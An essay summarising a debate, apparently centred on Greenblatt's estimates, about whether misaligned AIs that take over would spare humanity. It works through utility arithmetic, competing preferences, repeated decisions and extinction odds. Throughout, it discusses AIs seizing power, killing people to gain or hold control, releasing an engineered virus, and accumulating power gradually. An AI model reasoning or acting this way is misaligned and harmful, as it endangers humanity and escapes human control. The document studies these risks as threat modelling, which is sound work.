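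Suppose an AI values each galaxy at 1 and the survival of humanity at 0.001. It then values humanity as much as a hundred million stars. But if keeping humanity alive meant a month's delay, the AI would lose one thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or about 0.028. That is about 28 times the value it places on humanity, so it would let everyone die.

If *R* is the AI's total resources, *c* is the share it gives up by keeping people and *b* is the value it places on them, this AI keeps them only if

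$$b > cR.$$

As *R* grows, it has to care more to accept the same percentage loss. But the value of resources could instead rise more and more slowly, as it does for a person whose first thousand dollars pays for food and whose millionth pays for a slightly better boat. If the AI's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources plus *b*, it keeps people if

$$\ln\big(R(1-c)\big) + b > \ln R,$$

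which for small *c* is very close to *b* > *c*. The total has disappeared from the condition. An AI with this utility function and a bonus of one billionth would accept a loss of 8 parts in 100 billion whether it owned one star or four billion galaxies.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources in roughly this way. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is for misaligned AIs to accept modest payments instead of trying to rebel, but the same attitude could make them more willing to keep humanity. The attitude would have to cover all of an AI's goals, however, because a single goal without diminishing returns might outweigh the value it places on keeping people.

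Greenblatt replied to the reader that by slight caring he means being willing to devote about a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources to something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He said he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get an extra galaxy. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect the same of a superintelligence, because an AI that ignored how much it was giving up would be bad at many tasks.

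An AI can refuse to kill people for a galaxy without misjudging how big the galaxy is, just as someone can know exactly how much an inheritance is worth and still refuse to murder an aunt for it. The commenter does have a point about an AI that ignores quantities in general. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would probably not spare people, so his argument works only if the AI cares about the people who already exist, as Cohen thought humans do.

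Another calculation in the comments shows how much it matters whether an AI measures what it gives up as an amount or as a share. The calculation allows 8,000 kilograms of matter for each person, including what they need to live on. In one second, an ideal computer of that mass might do as many calculations as all existing computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concluded that no misaligned AI would keep flesh-and-blood humans. But 8,000 kilograms for each of eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that measures the loss as a share would give up almost nothing by keeping them.

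### Other wishes for the same planet

An AI that acts on its weak preferences might have several about the Earth. The reader who compared galaxies to fruit asked why it would act on a preference for preserving people and not on others that training might have produced. It might want to fill the planet with intelligent life, make everyone obey the law, or create lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Acting on any of these might kill people or leave them barely recognisable.

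If an AI has *m* equally strong wishes for the Earth and can fulfill only one, the chance that it keeps the human world is 1 in *m*, or 10% with ten wishes. This figure depends on how the wishes are counted, since ten ways to make the Earth beautiful could count as ten wishes or one. The wishes would also rarely be equally strong. If the wish to keep people were even slightly stronger than every other, the AI would always choose it.

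An AI's rival wishes might not require the same planet. It could move people into orbit and then use the Earth to make work for its personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few resources, even for an AI that was destroying the Earth for some other purpose. Rival wishes therefore threaten an intact Earth more than they threaten human survival. A wish about people themselves, such as making them all law-abiding, would be harder to satisfy away from them.

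There could also be too many other deserving causes. If the AI gives a billionth of its resources to everything it likes as much as humanity, a million such causes use up only a thousandth of what it has, but a billion use up everything, and it would have to turn down any more. Gwern's story of GPT-100 describes a long queue of such causes. Saving humanity alone would still take a tiny share of the AI's resources, but the AI could no longer help everyone who needed equally little.

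### Making the choice more than once

An AI may have to decide again and again to keep people alive, but it only has to decide once to kill them. The reader imagined an AI that picks actions at random but is more likely to pick the ones it prefers. This AI might well spare the Earth if it made only one choice, but a plan with many steps would give it many chances to change its mind and do something it liked better.

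Suppose the AI considers using the Earth for something else 10,000 times, and each time there is an independent 99.9% chance that it decides to keep people. The chance that they survive is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000.

| Number of independent decisions | Survival if each keeps people 99.9% of the time | Survival if each keeps people 99.999% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
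| 1 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 90.5% |

For people to have an even chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, the AI would have to spare them about 99.993% of the time.

But the 99.9% might describe our uncertainty about the AI's values rather than uncertainty in the AI. A consistent AI that had good reason to keep people the first time would decide the same way the next 9,999 times, unless something changed. People would then have a 99.9% chance of surviving all 10,000 decisions. The low figure applies best if many separate AIs each had the power to destroy the Earth, or if one AI's values kept drifting.

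An AI that wanted people to survive would have a reason to commit to preserving them instead of repeatedly reconsidering it. It could build the commitment into its successors, or give humanity a star and the means to defend it. Governments do something similar when they protect a forest by law instead of voting every year on whether to cut it down. Such a commitment would probably use few resources, but an AI that cared only slightly might not want to give up the chance to change its mind.

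### Turning prices into odds

Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people alive, on average, with a 25% chance of killing everyone. He considers three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---:|---|
| AIs expand their industry and don't spare people | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
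| AIs kill people to gain or hold on to power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs actively want people dead, or want to do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for industrial expansion depend on the AI caring slightly about people. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20%. The chance that the AI has this motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 times 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts this for other possibilities, including a 30% chance that the AI cares enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources.

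Greenblatt's 85% includes AIs that keep people because somebody else would pay them to, so it isn't a prediction that AIs will probably be kind. The payers might be aliens, or distant civilisations that never communicate with the AI but whose offers it can work out by reasoning about what they would want. Greenblatt thinks this kind of trade contributes somewhat more to the figure than kindness does. One reader objected that the highest bidder might want something else, such as perfectly preserved copies of people in storage. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered as bad as death. Nobody has any evidence about the bidders or what they want.

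Slight caring would do little to protect people during the takeover itself. Suppose killing everyone would raise an AI's chance of success from 90% to 91%. Sparing them would then mean giving up, in expectation, a hundredth of everything the AI hopes to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. One commenter thought an AI only a little more capable than humanity would have good reason to release an engineered virus, because people could still launch missiles or build a rival. Greenblatt replied that successful coups often kill few people, and that an AI might do better to build up power gradually than to provoke a violent response. It might no longer need to kill everyone by the time it could do so safely.

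He later became slightly more pessimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, to perhaps 35%.

Nesov's guess of 20% for extinction isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's similar estimate. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, while Nesov's guess covers the future as a whole and doesn't count a humanity restarted from archives as extinct. Nesov gives another 1% to futures that warp humanity in ways people wouldn't have wanted.

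Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He thinks people should usually act the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%, because even the survivors would have lost control of their future.
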